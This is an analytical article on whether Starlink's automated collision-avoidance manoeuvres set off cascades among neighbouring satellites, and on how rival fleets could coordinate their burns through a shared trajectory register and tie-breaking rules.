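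For a steady oscillation of frequency μ, λ equals *j*μ, where *j* is the square root of −1. The size of *H* is then the gain, the factor by which the oscillation grows or shrinks at each hop. It does not exceed 1 as long as

α1² + α3² μ² ≤ (α1 − μ²)² + α2² μ².

Expanding the right-hand side, cancelling α1² and dividing by μ² leaves

α2² − α3² − 2α1 + μ² ≥ 0.

Slow oscillations are the hardest case, because μ² is then almost zero and contributes nothing. The gain therefore stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if

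α2² − α3² − 2α1 ≥ 0.

Chen and colleagues prove that a ring of any size is stable exactly when this condition holds. In a ring, a disturbance that grows each time it passes from one spacecraft to the next returns to its starting point larger than when it left.

As an example, take α2 = 3 and α3 = 1, so that α2² − α3² = 8. The policy is stable if α1 is at most 4. The table compares a stable policy with one that reacts five times as strongly to the gap. The unit of time is arbitrary.

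| Frequency μ | Gain per hop, α1 = 2 | After ten hops | Gain per hop, α1 = 10 | After ten hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | below 0.0001 | 1.23 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | below 0.0001 | 0.53 | 0.002 |

With α1 = 10, the gain peaks at about 1.23, near a frequency of 2.4. At that frequency, a disturbance grows to about eight times its original size after ten hops. A test of two satellites would hardly reveal the problem, because the disturbance grows by only about 23% in a single hop.

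In the model, fewer satellites fit into the shell under a policy that makes each satellite slow down less than the one ahead. The gap between the two shrinks when they slow down, so the planned gap has to be wide enough to allow for this. According to Chen and colleagues, operators must therefore either accept cascades that use up their satellites' manoeuvres or give up capacity.

### Chains in Starlink's orbit data

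SpaceX does not publish its avoidance policy in this form, so Chen and colleagues inferred it from orbit data. They used 14.4 billion minute-by-minute records from the ephemerides of 5,309 Starlink satellites, covering December 2022 to January 2024. For other objects, they used coarser public orbit data (two-line elements) and 16.8 million conjunction reports. They took the planned layout from SpaceX's regulatory filings, measured how far each satellite departed from it, and estimated the three sensitivities from the satellites' accelerations.

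The estimate of α1 was usually about a hundred times larger than α2² and α3², so the inferred policy clearly violated the stability condition. In the model's terms, Starlink satellites reacted far too strongly to spacing and too weakly to speed.

Chen and colleagues then looked for actual chains of manoeuvres. A chain began when a conjunction with an outside object had a Pc of at least 1 in 100,000 and the Starlink satellite's semi-major axis (the average radius of its orbit) differed from its predicted value by at least 1 km. They then checked whether this change had narrowed the gap to a neighbouring Starlink satellite. If the neighbour later slowed down and widened the gap again, they counted its move as part of the chain and repeated the search from that neighbour.

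One chain began in June 2023, when NASA's weather satellite TROPICS-07 approached STARLINK-2068 with a collision probability of 1.64 in 100,000. Chen and colleagues traced 22 further manoeuvres before the chain stopped because two satellites were far enough apart in altitude. In another case, 27 further manoeuvres followed an encounter with a single fragment of Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia destroyed in a weapons test in 2021. The highest amplification factor was 41. Nearly all (97%) of the cascaded manoeuvres involved satellites in different orbital planes, near the points where the planes cross.

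The most striking result is that 81.4% of manoeuvres belonged to cascades, but the paper describes this in one place as a share of manoeuvres between Starlink satellites and in another as a share of all Starlink manoeuvres. If it is a share of all Starlink manoeuvres, *R* would be 0.814 and each outside object would lead to an average of 4.4 further manoeuvres. If it is a share of only those between Starlink satellites, *R* would be smaller, but it can't be calculated without knowing how many of those there were.

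### Watching the neighbour behind as well

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite respond to the neighbours on both sides, by calculating its usual response to the satellite ahead and subtracting the response it would make to the gap behind. A satellite then slows down if it is too close to the one ahead and speeds up if it is too close to the one behind. The fleet behaves like a ring of masses joined by springs and dampers, so a disturbance spreads in both directions and fades. Each satellite needs information only about its neighbours.

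The stability claim is sound, but the published proof does not establish it. The proof adds up the speed disturbances of all the satellites and divides by the total. In a wave that travels around the ring, some satellites are fast while others are slow, and the total is zero. The proof therefore covers only the case in which all satellites speed up or slow down together. Treating each wave separately repairs it. For a wave whose phase changes by an angle *k* from one satellite to the next, let *c* = 2 − 2cos *k*. The equation becomes

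λ² + *c*α3 λ + *c*α1 = 0.

Both solutions have a negative real part whenever *c*, α1 and α3 are positive, so every such wave dies away.

The same repair undermines a second claim, that any positive spacing prevents internal collisions. Gaps still narrow temporarily before a wave fades, and long waves fade slowly because their *c* is small. Satellites would need enough room for the largest temporary narrowing, which depends on the size of the first burn.

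No satellite has flown the two-sided policy, but Chen and colleagues tested it by emulation. They replayed a year of outside encounters and combined the inferred Starlink responses according to the new rule. In the two shells they examined, the amplification factor fell by 80% on average, and they report that the network would last eight times as long before its satellites ran out of manoeuvres.

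The eightfold figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If each outside object causes *A* further manoeuvres, cutting *A* by 80% reduces the total from 1 + *A* to 1 + 0.2*A*. The satellites' supply of manoeuvres would then last 2.9 times as long for an *A* of 4.4, and only about five times as long even for a very large *A*. Chen and colleagues also estimate that cascades wasted 79.5% of the network's lifetime, and recovering all of that would make the lifetime about five times as long.

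### Other explanations for the chains

A sequence of burns does not prove that each caused the next. Starlink satellites also burn for station-keeping, often daily, and a correction that happens to widen a gap looks the same in the data as a dodge. If a neighbour made a matching burn by coincidence half the time, a false chain of 22 would follow about one trigger in four million. At 80%, it would follow about one in 135, and a year of data would contain many false chains. Starting the same search from satellites that had not met an outside object would show how often false chains occur, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

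The 1 km threshold for detecting the first burn is also too high for ordinary avoidance manoeuvres. Changing the semi-major axis by 1 km takes a velocity change of about 55 cm per second, some 45 times the 1.2 cm per second that is enough for an avoidance manoeuvre twelve hours ahead. A search with this threshold misses most small avoidance manoeuvres and favours large movements that merely coincide with a conjunction, such as a satellite's transfer to another slot. Large movements are more likely to disturb neighbours, so chains that begin with them may not be typical.

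Later work confirms that many movements have other causes. In *Starlink Constellation*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) searched public orbit data for satellites that moved unusually compared with the rest of their shell. In five large shells they found 45,945 daily movements over 174 days. They matched 74.6% to a conjunction above SpaceX's threshold within a day of the movement and 1.1% to the initial positioning of new satellites, which left about a quarter unexplained. A match does not prove that the conjunction caused the movement, and they did not trace chains of movements.

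Their method also missed many burns. It found about 197 avoidance manoeuvres a day in the five shells, which contained roughly two thirds of the fleet. SpaceX's count for the half-year to November 2025, which overlaps with the study period, works out at about 810 a day, and the difference in coverage explains only part of the gap. Ali and colleagues consider their result consistent with a SpaceX figure of about 275 a day, but that figure matches SpaceX's reports from 2024.

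Ali and colleagues' description of the first shell raises a further question about the inferred policy. Chen and colleagues took the planned layout from the filings, which prescribe 22 evenly spaced satellites per plane. Since 2021, however, the regular satellites have been 20 degrees apart, or 18 per plane. Others fly close beside them in pairs and threes, probably as spares. A constant error in the planned gap would not necessarily distort α1, which describes how the response changes with the gap, but mistaking a spare's intended position for a disturbance could distort it.

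The model also differs from Starlink in that its satellites respond continuously to every change in spacing, whereas a Starlink satellite dodges only when the risk exceeds a threshold. If the normal gaps are well above the distance that triggers a dodge, a small disturbance causes no avoidance response, and α1 for avoidance is zero. The satellite's station-keeping software does respond, but it steers the satellite back to its own assigned box rather than away from a neighbour, so the correction does not pass the disturbance on.

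The comparison with cars is also loose for the 97% of cascaded manoeuvres that involved different orbital planes, because those satellites cross at high speed instead of following one another. But two satellites in the same shell meet near the same crossing points on every orbit, with nearly the same difference in timing, and this difference can be treated like the gap between cars.

Finally, the model leaves out the onboard check of each new path against stored CDMs. This check should prevent most immediate follow-on manoeuvres if the CDMs are up to date. It covers only the next twelve hours, so it does not prevent later ones, which Hejduk and colleagues describe as "simply accepted". SpaceX therefore knows that some burns lead to others, but no public source gives the number that do.

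### What the manoeuvre counts reveal

Chen and colleagues regard the rapid rise in the number of Starlink's manoeuvres as evidence of instability. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) warns against interpreting such totals without accounting for fleet size, and proposes dividing them by the average number of active satellites. The resulting rates per satellite show a different pattern from the totals. The paper also lists the secondary conjunctions that a manoeuvre induces among the drawbacks of collision avoidance.

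| Half-year ending | Manoeuvres | Per satellite per year | Pc threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 13,612 | 12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2023 | 24,410 | 12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | about 50,000 | 28 | 1 in a million |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 36 (first generation), 46 (second) | 3 in 10 million |

The first row comes from SpaceX (2022), and the second from *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites*. The total rose by 79% from the first row to the second, while the rate per satellite stayed the same. The second row covers most of the months in which Chen and colleagues found that internal manoeuvres kept increasing although the number of first-generation satellites hardly changed. An unstable policy should have raised the rate, unless encounters with outside objects became rarer at the same time.

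In Pultarova (2024), *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*, Hugh Lewis suggests that high solar activity was clearing debris from Starlink's altitudes by thickening the upper atmosphere. He attributes the doubling of manoeuvres in early 2024 mostly to the tighter threshold, and estimates that without it the total would have stayed near 25,000. Some of the increase could still have come from manoeuvres setting off others, because a tighter threshold also makes satellites respond to more of their neighbours' movements and so raises *R*.

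SpaceX's 2022 figures set an upper limit on the average chain. Of the 13,612 manoeuvres, almost 1,700 avoided debris from Cosmos 1408. Even if these had triggered all the others, the average amplification factor would have been about seven. The chain of 27 was therefore exceptional, unless conditions changed sharply in the following months. SpaceX stated that it manoeuvred more for this debris than for any other objects, but did not specify whether the comparison included its own satellites. If it did, manoeuvres to avoid them made up less than an eighth of the total.

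The 2026 report lists the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often in the half-year to May.

| Object | Operator as listed | Manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Tiantie Keji | GUOX / ZJ Lab | 1,809 |
| Honghu 2 | Hongqing Technology | 1,740 |
| NuSat-41 | Satellogic | 1,457 |
| NuSat-48 | Satellogic | 1,422 |
| Chongzhou | GUOX / ZJ Lab | 1,390 |
| VSP RF C1 | Aerospacelab | 1,312 |
| NuSat-44 | Satellogic | 1,243 |
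| NuSat-50 | Satellogic | 1,070 |
| Yaogan-36 04C | People's Republic of China | 1,057 |
| Neijiang Gaoxin | GUOX / ZJ Lab | 1,041 |

All ten objects belong to other operators, but they account for only 13,541 of the 207,152 manoeuvres, or about 6.5%, so the ranking does not show that Starlink satellites seldom dodge each other. Ranking single objects would also hide internal manoeuvres spread across a large fleet. If 81.4% of all manoeuvres were internal and each of 10,000 satellites caused an equal number, each would have caused only about 17. SpaceX could settle much of the question by publishing how many manoeuvres its own satellites caused.

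Ordinary traffic could account for the number of avoidance manoeuvres Starlink satellites make, without any chains of manoeuvres. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often objects would pass within 1 km of a Starlink satellite if nobody manoeuvred. A formula that treats the objects like randomly moving gas particles gave one such approach every 47 seconds, and a simulation based on real orbits gave one every 1.1 minutes. Starlink satellites together made one avoidance manoeuvre every 1.8 minutes at the time. The comparison is rough, because operators act on probability rather than a fixed distance, and neither calculation included station-keeping.

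Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Chen and colleagues or repeated their reconstruction. Their work shows that a plausible avoidance policy can be unstable and gives reasons to examine Starlink's, but the evidence that most Starlink manoeuvres were part of cascades is weak.

### Counting the conjunctions that disappear

A manoeuvre can also remove later conjunctions by chance. In traffic without a pattern, the new path is about as likely as the old one to need further manoeuvres. The first manoeuvre would then cause some of the satellite's later ones, but these would replace others it no longer needs, and the fleet's total would hardly change.

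Researchers who simulate air traffic measure this net change with a domino effect parameter. They run the same traffic twice, once with aircraft holding their courses regardless of conflicts (predicted losses of safe separation) and once with aircraft avoiding them. If *N*₀ is the number of conflicts in the first run and *N*₁ the number in the second, the parameter is

*N*₁ / *N*₀ − 1.

A value of zero means that avoidance creates as many conflicts as it removes by chance, and a negative value means that it removes more than it creates. If no original conflict disappears by chance and every conflict leads to one manoeuvre, the parameter equals *R*/(1 − *R*).

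Suppose a constellation's first run has 1,000 conjunctions that call for action and its second has 1,250. The domino parameter is 0.25. If all 1,000 original conjunctions remain, 250 of the 1,250 manoeuvres are follow-ons, and *R* is 0.2. If 100 of the originals disappear and 350 new conjunctions appear, the parameter is still 0.25, but *R* is 0.28. The domino parameter measures the fleet's extra work, while *R* measures how strongly the satellites' decisions depend on each other. A safety case needs both, because two policies with the same total number of manoeuvres can differ in how far a disturbance spreads.

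Thiele and colleagues' estimate resembles the first run, but their close approaches and SpaceX's manoeuvres are different kinds of event, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid parameter. An operator could calculate the parameter by replaying its own traffic with its real policy. It could also estimate *R* directly from its logs by checking, for each manoeuvre, whether the conjunction already existed before the previous burn.

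Rao (2024), in *Close Encounters of the LEO Kind*, used the weapons test that destroyed Cosmos 1408 as a natural experiment on the net effect of avoidance manoeuvres, comparing predicted approaches within 5 km before and after the test. After encountering the fragments, satellites had fewer encounters with other objects, especially if they had previously been closely linked to Cosmos 1408 through a network of close approaches. If dodging the fragments had set off long chains throughout low Earth orbit, an increase would have been more likely. Rao also found that automated manoeuvres reduced the risk of collision cascades, in which debris from one collision causes others, but made satellites' decisions depend more on each other. The study covers traffic as a whole, so it does not rule out long chains within one fleet.

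### Layouts that keep chains short

Inside a constellation, the operator arranges the slots so that satellites pass each other at a safe distance, and a satellite that leaves its slot loses some of that protection. *R* therefore depends on how much room the layout leaves between satellites compared with the size of a typical dodge.

The main design choice is phasing, which determines how far the satellites in one plane are ahead of those in the next. Good phasing makes satellites from different planes reach each crossing at different times. Chen and colleagues confirm that SpaceX chose a phasing that increases the smallest distance between satellites. Ali and colleagues found that the regular satellites of the first shell occupy 72 planes of 18 satellites, with a shift of 12.5 degrees from one plane to the next. If all these satellites kept exactly to circular orbits at 552 km, no two would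 come closer than roughly 50 km.

The change in altitude determines how quickly a dodge uses up that distance. After a burn of 1.2 cm per second, the satellite falls behind its slot by about 3 km a day. It would take nearly three weeks to meet the nearest regular satellite at a crossing, and station-keeping normally corrects the drift long before then. A satellite that climbs by 1 km falls behind by about 140 km a day and could reach that crossing in ten hours. Small, early burns followed by a prompt return to the slot should therefore keep *R* among regular satellites close to zero.

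According to Ali and colleagues, regular satellites make up about 75 to 80% of the first shell. Most of the others fly in close groups, and a few occupy irregular positions. The phasing of the regular satellites does not guarantee a safe distance for a satellite at an arbitrary position or one moving between slots. If long chains do occur, they may well be among these satellites. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing positions for spares as carefully as for the rest.

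Another approach is to separate the planes by altitude. Reiland, Rosengren and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Minimizing Collisions in Satellite Mega-Constellations*, examined the planned OneWeb and Starlink constellations with each plane in its own thin shell, 600 m from the next. They used orbits whose altitude varies as little as possible under the Earth's irregular gravity and the pull of the Sun and Moon, so that neighbouring shells do not overlap. They concluded that this can significantly reduce the risk of collisions within a constellation while hardly changing its design. A burn of 1.2 cm per second changes a satellite's altitude by less than a tenth of the 600 m, so it creates no conjunction with the next plane, but a burn that changes the altitude by a kilometre would take the satellite into the next plane's shell.

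However, separating the planes by altitude would take up about 43 km in a constellation with 72 planes, leaving less room for other operators. Satellites at different altitudes also circle the Earth at slightly different rates, so the phasing between planes no longer stays fixed, and safety depends on each satellite holding its altitude.

Either layout protects only satellites that can still manoeuvre. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated in *Self-induced collision risk of the Starlink constellation* that if 1% of the satellites in Starlink's first phase failed, the probability of a collision within the constellation would be 86.2%. That is close to the risk they found from all objects larger than 6 cm over five years of service. A failed satellite drifts through the slots of its former neighbours and forces them to dodge, so it can start chains of manoeuvres even in a shell whose working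 satellites never disturb each other. An estimate of *R* is therefore too low for a real constellation if it assumes a perfectly kept layout and leaves out failed satellites, spares and satellites in transit.

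## Two autonomous fleets in the same orbits

Within one constellation, a single operator controls the rules and the layout, and can change either if cascades grow too long. Nobody has that control where two constellations overlap. If both fleets plan their own burns at short notice, their operators need a way to exchange plans before the satellites act on them, and a rule for which satellite gives way. NASA and SpaceX worked out such an arrangement for NASA's Starling swarm and Starlink.

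### Why screening every eight hours is too slow

Suppose fleets A and B both finalize their burns five hours ahead, as Starlink satellites on station typically do, and both rely on screening at 00:00, 08:00 and 16:00. Their operators have agreed that A will do all the avoiding. The 08:00 screening predicts that a satellite from A will meet one from B at 22:00.

1. At 09:00, A's satellite settles on an avoidance burn for 14:00.
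2. At 10:00, B's satellite settles on a routine station-keeping burn for 15:00. Its software knows only A's old path, and under the agreement it has no duty to dodge.
3. Both satellites burn. If the burns delay them equally, they are still due to meet, slightly later than before.
4. The 16:00 run reveals the new danger. A's satellite can dodge again, but B's may have settled on another burn by then, and the next run comes two hours after the encounter.

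More generally, let *n* be the notice a satellite gives, meaning the time between settling on a burn and making it. Let *L* be the time the new plan takes to reach the other fleet, and *r* the time the other fleet needs to respond. The other fleet can allow for the burn only if

*n* ≥ *L* + *r*.

When screening runs every eight hours, *L* can reach the 16 hours that Newman and Hejduk allow for, but a Starlink satellite typically gives five hours' notice or less. So the condition can fail no matter how quickly the other fleet responds.

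Operators can either lengthen the notice or shorten the delay. NASA lengthens the notice in its standing agreement with SpaceX, announcing burns 24 hours ahead and keeping to the announced plan. If every fleet did this, none could react quickly, and quick reaction is much of the reason for automating manoeuvres. Nathan Benz, who managed the Starling test, told NASA that satellites that can react within a few hours instead of three days could make new kinds of observation. The Starling engineers therefore shortened the delay.

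### A shared register of trajectories

Starling ended up near Starlink by accident. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a shared rocket launch was originally going to deliver the swarm to 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink constellation. Negotiations with the launch provider raised the orbit somewhat, but conjunctions remained, most of them below the usual thresholds for action. Work on a solution began in 2021, and NASA's Ames Research Center adapted Freddie, a system it had developed to keep drones apart.

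In this design, a central computer on the ground holds the latest ephemeris of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new one, the computer compares it with all the others and sends out CDMs in less than a minute. Operators could instead exchange ephemerides and do their own screening, but each would then repeat the same work.

An operator labels each submission in one of three ways.

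| Label | What the operator means | When it becomes the satellite's current path | Who receives the CDMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | "I am exploring this path" | Never | The submitting operator only |
| Candidate-definitive | "I will fly this path if it is clear" | If no conjunction exceeds a risk limit chosen by the operator | Both operators if it passes, otherwise only the submitting one |
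| Definitive | "I intend to fly this path" | Immediately, whatever conjunctions it creates | Both operators |

The candidate label lets an operator test several burns without alarming anyone about paths it may never use. An operator can also submit a ranked list as candidate-definitive, and the computer adopts the highest-ranked path that passes. This suits satellites that contact the ground too rarely to revise a plan over several exchanges. Fast screening helps these satellites only partly, because *L* also includes the wait for ground contact.

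The designers first thought that everyone should use the candidate-definitive label. The register would then contain only paths that had passed screening, and any satellite wanting to change course would have to find another clear path. This rule would prevent the mutual delay described earlier if the computer handled submissions one at a time. The computer would accept the first satellite's delay and reject the second's, because the second would now lead to a collision.

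### Why first come, first served failed

Hejduk and colleagues abandoned this idea because space weather or the arrival of a satellite that cannot manoeuvre can make a path unsafe after it has passed screening. The operator who happens to submit next then has to move.

The fleet that submits updates more often therefore has to dodge more often. Suppose that fleet A submits every hour and fleet B once a day, and that drift creates a danger at a random moment. On average A's next submission is half an hour away, while B's is equally likely to come at any time in the next 24 hours. The chance that B submits first is 0.5/24, or about 2%, so A has to dodge in the other 98% of cases. B could exploit this by submitting as rarely as possible, although its satellites would be safer if it submitted more often.

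Requiring everyone to submit hourly would stop operators from exploiting the rule in this way, but the result would still be arbitrary. If A always submits on the hour and B one minute later, A will submit first after any danger that arises in the 59 minutes between B's submission and A's next one. A would then do 59 of every 60 dodges because of when the two operators happened to schedule their submissions. The rule also doesn't take into account which satellite could move more easily or what either would lose by moving.

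### Why there is no central arbiter

Hejduk and colleagues also rejected using a central authority, which could take such differences into account. The authority would hold details of each satellite and apply rules to decide which one should move, withdrawing a path it had already accepted if necessary. It would need rules for every pair of operators, and even 70 operators form 2,415 pairs. Each operator would have to disclose possibly proprietary details and accept the authority's logic. The researchers thought this would be hard to arrange even within the United States or Europe, and unrealistic internationally.

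A central authority would also have to implement every private agreement between operators and keep up with any changes. For example, OneWeb's satellites regularly climb and descend through Starlink's shells, and the two companies can agree on rules for that traffic, even from day to day during busy periods. The authority could do nothing if an operator refused an order, and an order could also go unanswered because a ground station was down.

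### Claiming a conjunction

In the design they chose, operators may use any of the three labels. When a submission creates a dangerous conjunction, the computer lists the conjunction on a board that both operators can see, and they decide between themselves who will move. Each entry has one of three states.

- **None:** neither operator has taken a position. Each therefore knows that the other has not committed to a manoeuvre, and can claim the conjunction if time is running out.
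- **Claimed:** one operator has promised to submit a new path that resolves the conjunction without creating another above its own risk limit. The other should try not to change its path until the encounter is over.
- **Refused:** one operator will not move. Its satellite may have no propulsion or be out of order, or the warning may have come too late. The operator may also consider the risk acceptable, or may share its data only as a courtesy.

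Once the new path passes screening, the board greys out the entry but keeps it visible, and reactivates it if the risk rises again. National licensing agencies can later inspect the record and penalise their own operators for failing to act. They need not consider which side moved, as long as one did when necessary and both accepted the arrangement.

A claim is weaker than the guarantees in Abadi and Lamport's theory, because the operator making it depends on the other operator staying on its path, but the other is only required to try to do so. If the other operator does submit a new path, both operators receive the resulting CDMs within about a minute. The design therefore relies on detecting a broken assumption quickly, which works only if enough time remains for another burn.

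Operators' risk limits also affect who moves. A conjunction goes on the board if its risk exceeds either operator's limit. With a position uncertainty of 100 m, as in the earlier illustration, about 60% of the encounters that exceed SpaceX's limit fall below the customary limit of 1 in 10,000. An operator with the customary limit could refuse to move for any of these, leaving SpaceX to dodge.

### What the flight test did

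Hejduk and colleagues planned a nine-month experiment starting in January 2024. The operators would set the threshold for action artificially low so that harmless encounters would trigger the procedure. People would monitor the procedure, could stop it, and would handle any serious conjunction themselves. NASA could adjust Starling's altitude to produce a suitable number of encounters.

NASA's account of the result describes one manoeuvre, in which Starling accepted responsibility through the screening service, then planned and executed a burn on board that resolved a close approach to a Starlink satellite. This reversed the usual roles, since SpaceX normally moves when the other operator shares its trajectory. Ames had been due to build the central computer, but SpaceX implemented the service instead. NASA credits the experiment with helping to validate the service.

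A later NASA page, revised in March 2026, calls the same event a "conjunction simulation test". Starling made a real burn, but the danger was evidently simulated or exaggerated, as planned. The test shows that a claim can lead to a burn that no one on the ground designed. NASA reports no figures on screening times, lost messages or disputed claims, and describes no case in which both fleets planned to move at once.

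One success is also very little evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a procedure that fails 95% of the time. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts fail would take about 300 successes in a row, assuming the attempts are independent and resemble real conjunctions.

### Ways to break the tie

Whatever the register looks like, two satellites running the same software need a way to take on different duties. Operators can rank the satellites beforehand, let one side claim the duty, divide the time before the encounter between them, or choose at random.

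**Fixed priority** needs no messages at the time of the conjunction, but the burden of dodging falls on whoever ranks lowest. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, a NASA study, notes that dodging uses fuel and can interrupt a mission, for example when an imaging satellite misses a picture a customer ordered. Starlink in effect ranks itself lowest in most encounters. SpaceX reports that, outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026. If a second large fleet also ranked itself lowest, satellites from both fleets would dodge at once when they met.

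A ranking can divide avoidance maneuvers between the fleets without negotiation. Every catalogued object has a number, so the satellite with the lower number could move if the sum of the two numbers is even, and the one with the higher number if the sum is odd. Both satellites would reach the same answer, and over many pairs each fleet would make about half the maneuvers. But any fixed ranking fails if the satellite that should move cannot, perhaps because its thruster is broken, and the other does not find out in time.

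**Claiming** allows for broken thrusters, because an operator can refuse to manoeuvre, but both sides may wait for each other. Hejduk and colleagues give the example of one operator that must commit 24 hours before closest approach and another that can decide 12 hours before. The second operator could always leave the manoeuvre to the first by waiting. The first could also refuse, but would then have to trust the second to act. If the first does not give in, the second has to make a burn twice as large, because it starts 12 hours ahead instead of 24. Hejduk and colleagues see no design that removes this problem, and leave it to licensing authorities to set fair rules.

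SpaceX currently **divides responsibility by time** with operators whose satellites pass through its shells. The other operator is responsible for avoidance while closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. If the other satellite has not moved far enough by then, the Starlink satellite can still move. The operators need not contact each other for every conjunction, so SpaceX often does not know whether another operator moved to avoid a Starlink satellite, and cannot count these manoeuvres accurately.

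Giving each satellite its own period to act provides a second chance to avoid a collision. If each side fails to act in 1% of cases, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 1 case in 10,000. But an outage of the catalogue they both use can disable both at once. The handover can also fail if the first satellite burns just before its period ends, because the second may start planning from the old path. A gap of at least *L* therefore has to separate the two periods. There is no second chance if the danger appears after the handover, as in the case of STARLINK-2140.

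**Random choice** treats both sides equally and needs no ranking. Each satellite randomly picks one of two options, such as arriving early or late, and publishes its choice. If the choices clash, both pick again. Each round has a 50% chance of a clash, so the chance that the conflict remains after *m* rounds is 1/2^*m*.

| Rounds | Chance that the conflict remains | Time needed with screening every 8 hours | Time needed at 10 minutes per round |
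|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 3% | 40 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 0.1% | 80 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 14 | 0.006% | 112 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A Starlink satellite recomputes its path roughly every ten minutes. At that pace, random choice could settle most conflicts well before a burn is due. With eight-hour screening, five rounds would use up most of the 48 hours that the satellite's software looks ahead. Under the earlier assumptions, two satellites that choose the same delay collide in only about 1 in 200 cases, so the 3% chance of conflict left after five rounds amounts to a collision risk of about 1.6 in 10,000. That is still above the customary threshold, but a sixth round brings it below.

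Random choice can also fail in software because computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value. If two satellites run the same program and take that value from the same conjunction message, they will make the same "random" choice every time. Each must use a source of randomness that the other does not share.

Division by time seems the best of these rules for two large fleets because it does not depend on a single operator acting. It still needs a fallback for late warnings, such as a fixed ranking that applies in the last few hours unless either side reports a fault.

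### Two encounters that people settled

In two well-known encounters, the operators had no such rule. On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. By ESA's account, its team contacted SpaceX on 28 August and learned within a day that SpaceX had no plans to act. The estimated collision risk then rose to about 1 in 1,000, above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA raised Aeolus by 350 m by firing its thrusters half an orbit before closest approach.

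SpaceX said the risk was only about 1 in 50,000 when the teams exchanged emails on 28 August, and that both teams considered a manoeuvre unnecessary. The US Air Force later estimated the risk at 1.69 in 1,000. SpaceX said its on-duty operator missed further messages because of a fault in its paging system, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

The accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on what SpaceX's first reply meant. SpaceX described it as a judgement about a risk that was still low. ESA treated it as a promise not to move the satellite, and later explained that early contact had let it act knowing the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path. The promise held partly because SpaceX missed the later messages. If SpaceX's operator had seen the higher risk and moved the satellite without telling ESA, both satellites would have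 left their predicted paths.

In the second encounter, on 30 March 2021, a newly launched OneWeb satellite was climbing through Starlink's altitude. OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, told reporters that the US Space Force had sent urgent warnings of a 1.3% collision probability and a predicted miss distance of about 60 m. He said SpaceX switched off its automated avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer around the Starlink satellite.

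SpaceX disputed this in a letter to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the following month. It denied that there had been a near miss and wrote that the risk had never exceeded the threshold for a manoeuvre. It also said that the satellites would have missed each other anyway and that OneWeb had asked it to switch the system off temporarily. The two accounts of the risk can both be right only if they are based on different data or refer to different times.

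Both companies agreed, however, that the automated system was off while OneWeb manoeuvred. Turning off one side's automation sets a fixed priority for a single encounter, and it solved the immediate problem by making the Starlink satellite's path predictable. It is a poor routine method because a satellite with its avoidance system off may fail to avoid other objects. Division by time gives the climbing satellite the same freedom to move first but leaves Starlink's system on as a backup.

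### Who shares trajectories in late 2026

All these rules assume that both satellites' paths are known. SpaceX now offers all operators free screening on its Space Safety platform, evidently a successor to the service that Starling tested. Participants upload their ephemerides and can download those of others. The Russian article *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* reports that the platform also analyses how accurate an operator's past predictions were. More than a dozen operators took part in a closed trial before SpaceX announced wider access in early 2026. In August, SmallSat News (2026) reported the operational rollout of Stargaze, which supplies some of the platform's data.

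Many operators still share nothing, including those of about half of the roughly 650 manoeuvring satellites that Starlink encountered in 2026. SpaceX's count of close approaches soon after unannounced manoeuvres works out to about 900 a day, but the collision risk can't be calculated from this figure without data on how close the objects came.

In October 2026, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls presented a chart in which Chinese and Russian operators accounted for most of the problem, but which also included some operators from the United States, Europe and Japan, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*. No global treaty obliges operators to share their plans. Tesla Mag reports that some regard their plans as a commercial secret, while others want to share them but cannot get their government's permission. In its guidance for operators, SpaceX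 argues that ephemerides are critical for safe flight and that nobody should treat them as proprietary. Eutelsat (2026), the owner of OneWeb, wants governments to adopt suitable rules.

Rivals can cooperate without being generally open with each other. In October 2025 China and NASA coordinated to avoid a collision for the first time, and neither shared more than was necessary, according to Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*. Contact of this kind can settle an occasional conjunction, but it would hardly keep up with two fleets that each make hundreds of manoeuvres a day.

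#### Trajectories that arrive late or wrong

Even operators that share ephemerides may do so irregularly or inaccurately. SpaceX told the FCC that some upload them only before a planned burn or after radar has revealed a danger. Others stop uploading for long periods. Some files describe impossible paths, such as one that hits the ground for a satellite in a stable circular orbit.

An ephemeris with too small a covariance is harder to notice. Suppose two satellites are due to pass 1 km apart, with a true uncertainty of 1 km. With a combined radius of 10 m, the Pc is about 3 in 100,000, a hundred times SpaceX's threshold. If the operator states an uncertainty of 100 m, the calculated Pc is practically zero and neither satellite moves out of the way. A register therefore needs to compare predictions with later measurements, as SpaceX's platform does, and warn users about operators whose stated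 uncertainties are too small.

Newly launched satellites also go unscreened for a period that SpaceX puts at between a day and several weeks, because the screening required for a launch ends before the military has catalogued the satellites and begun to screen them. SpaceX takes two precautions that many operators skip. It launches its satellites to about 300 km, where there is little traffic, and it arranges temporary catalogue numbers so that it can submit their ephemerides soon after deployment.

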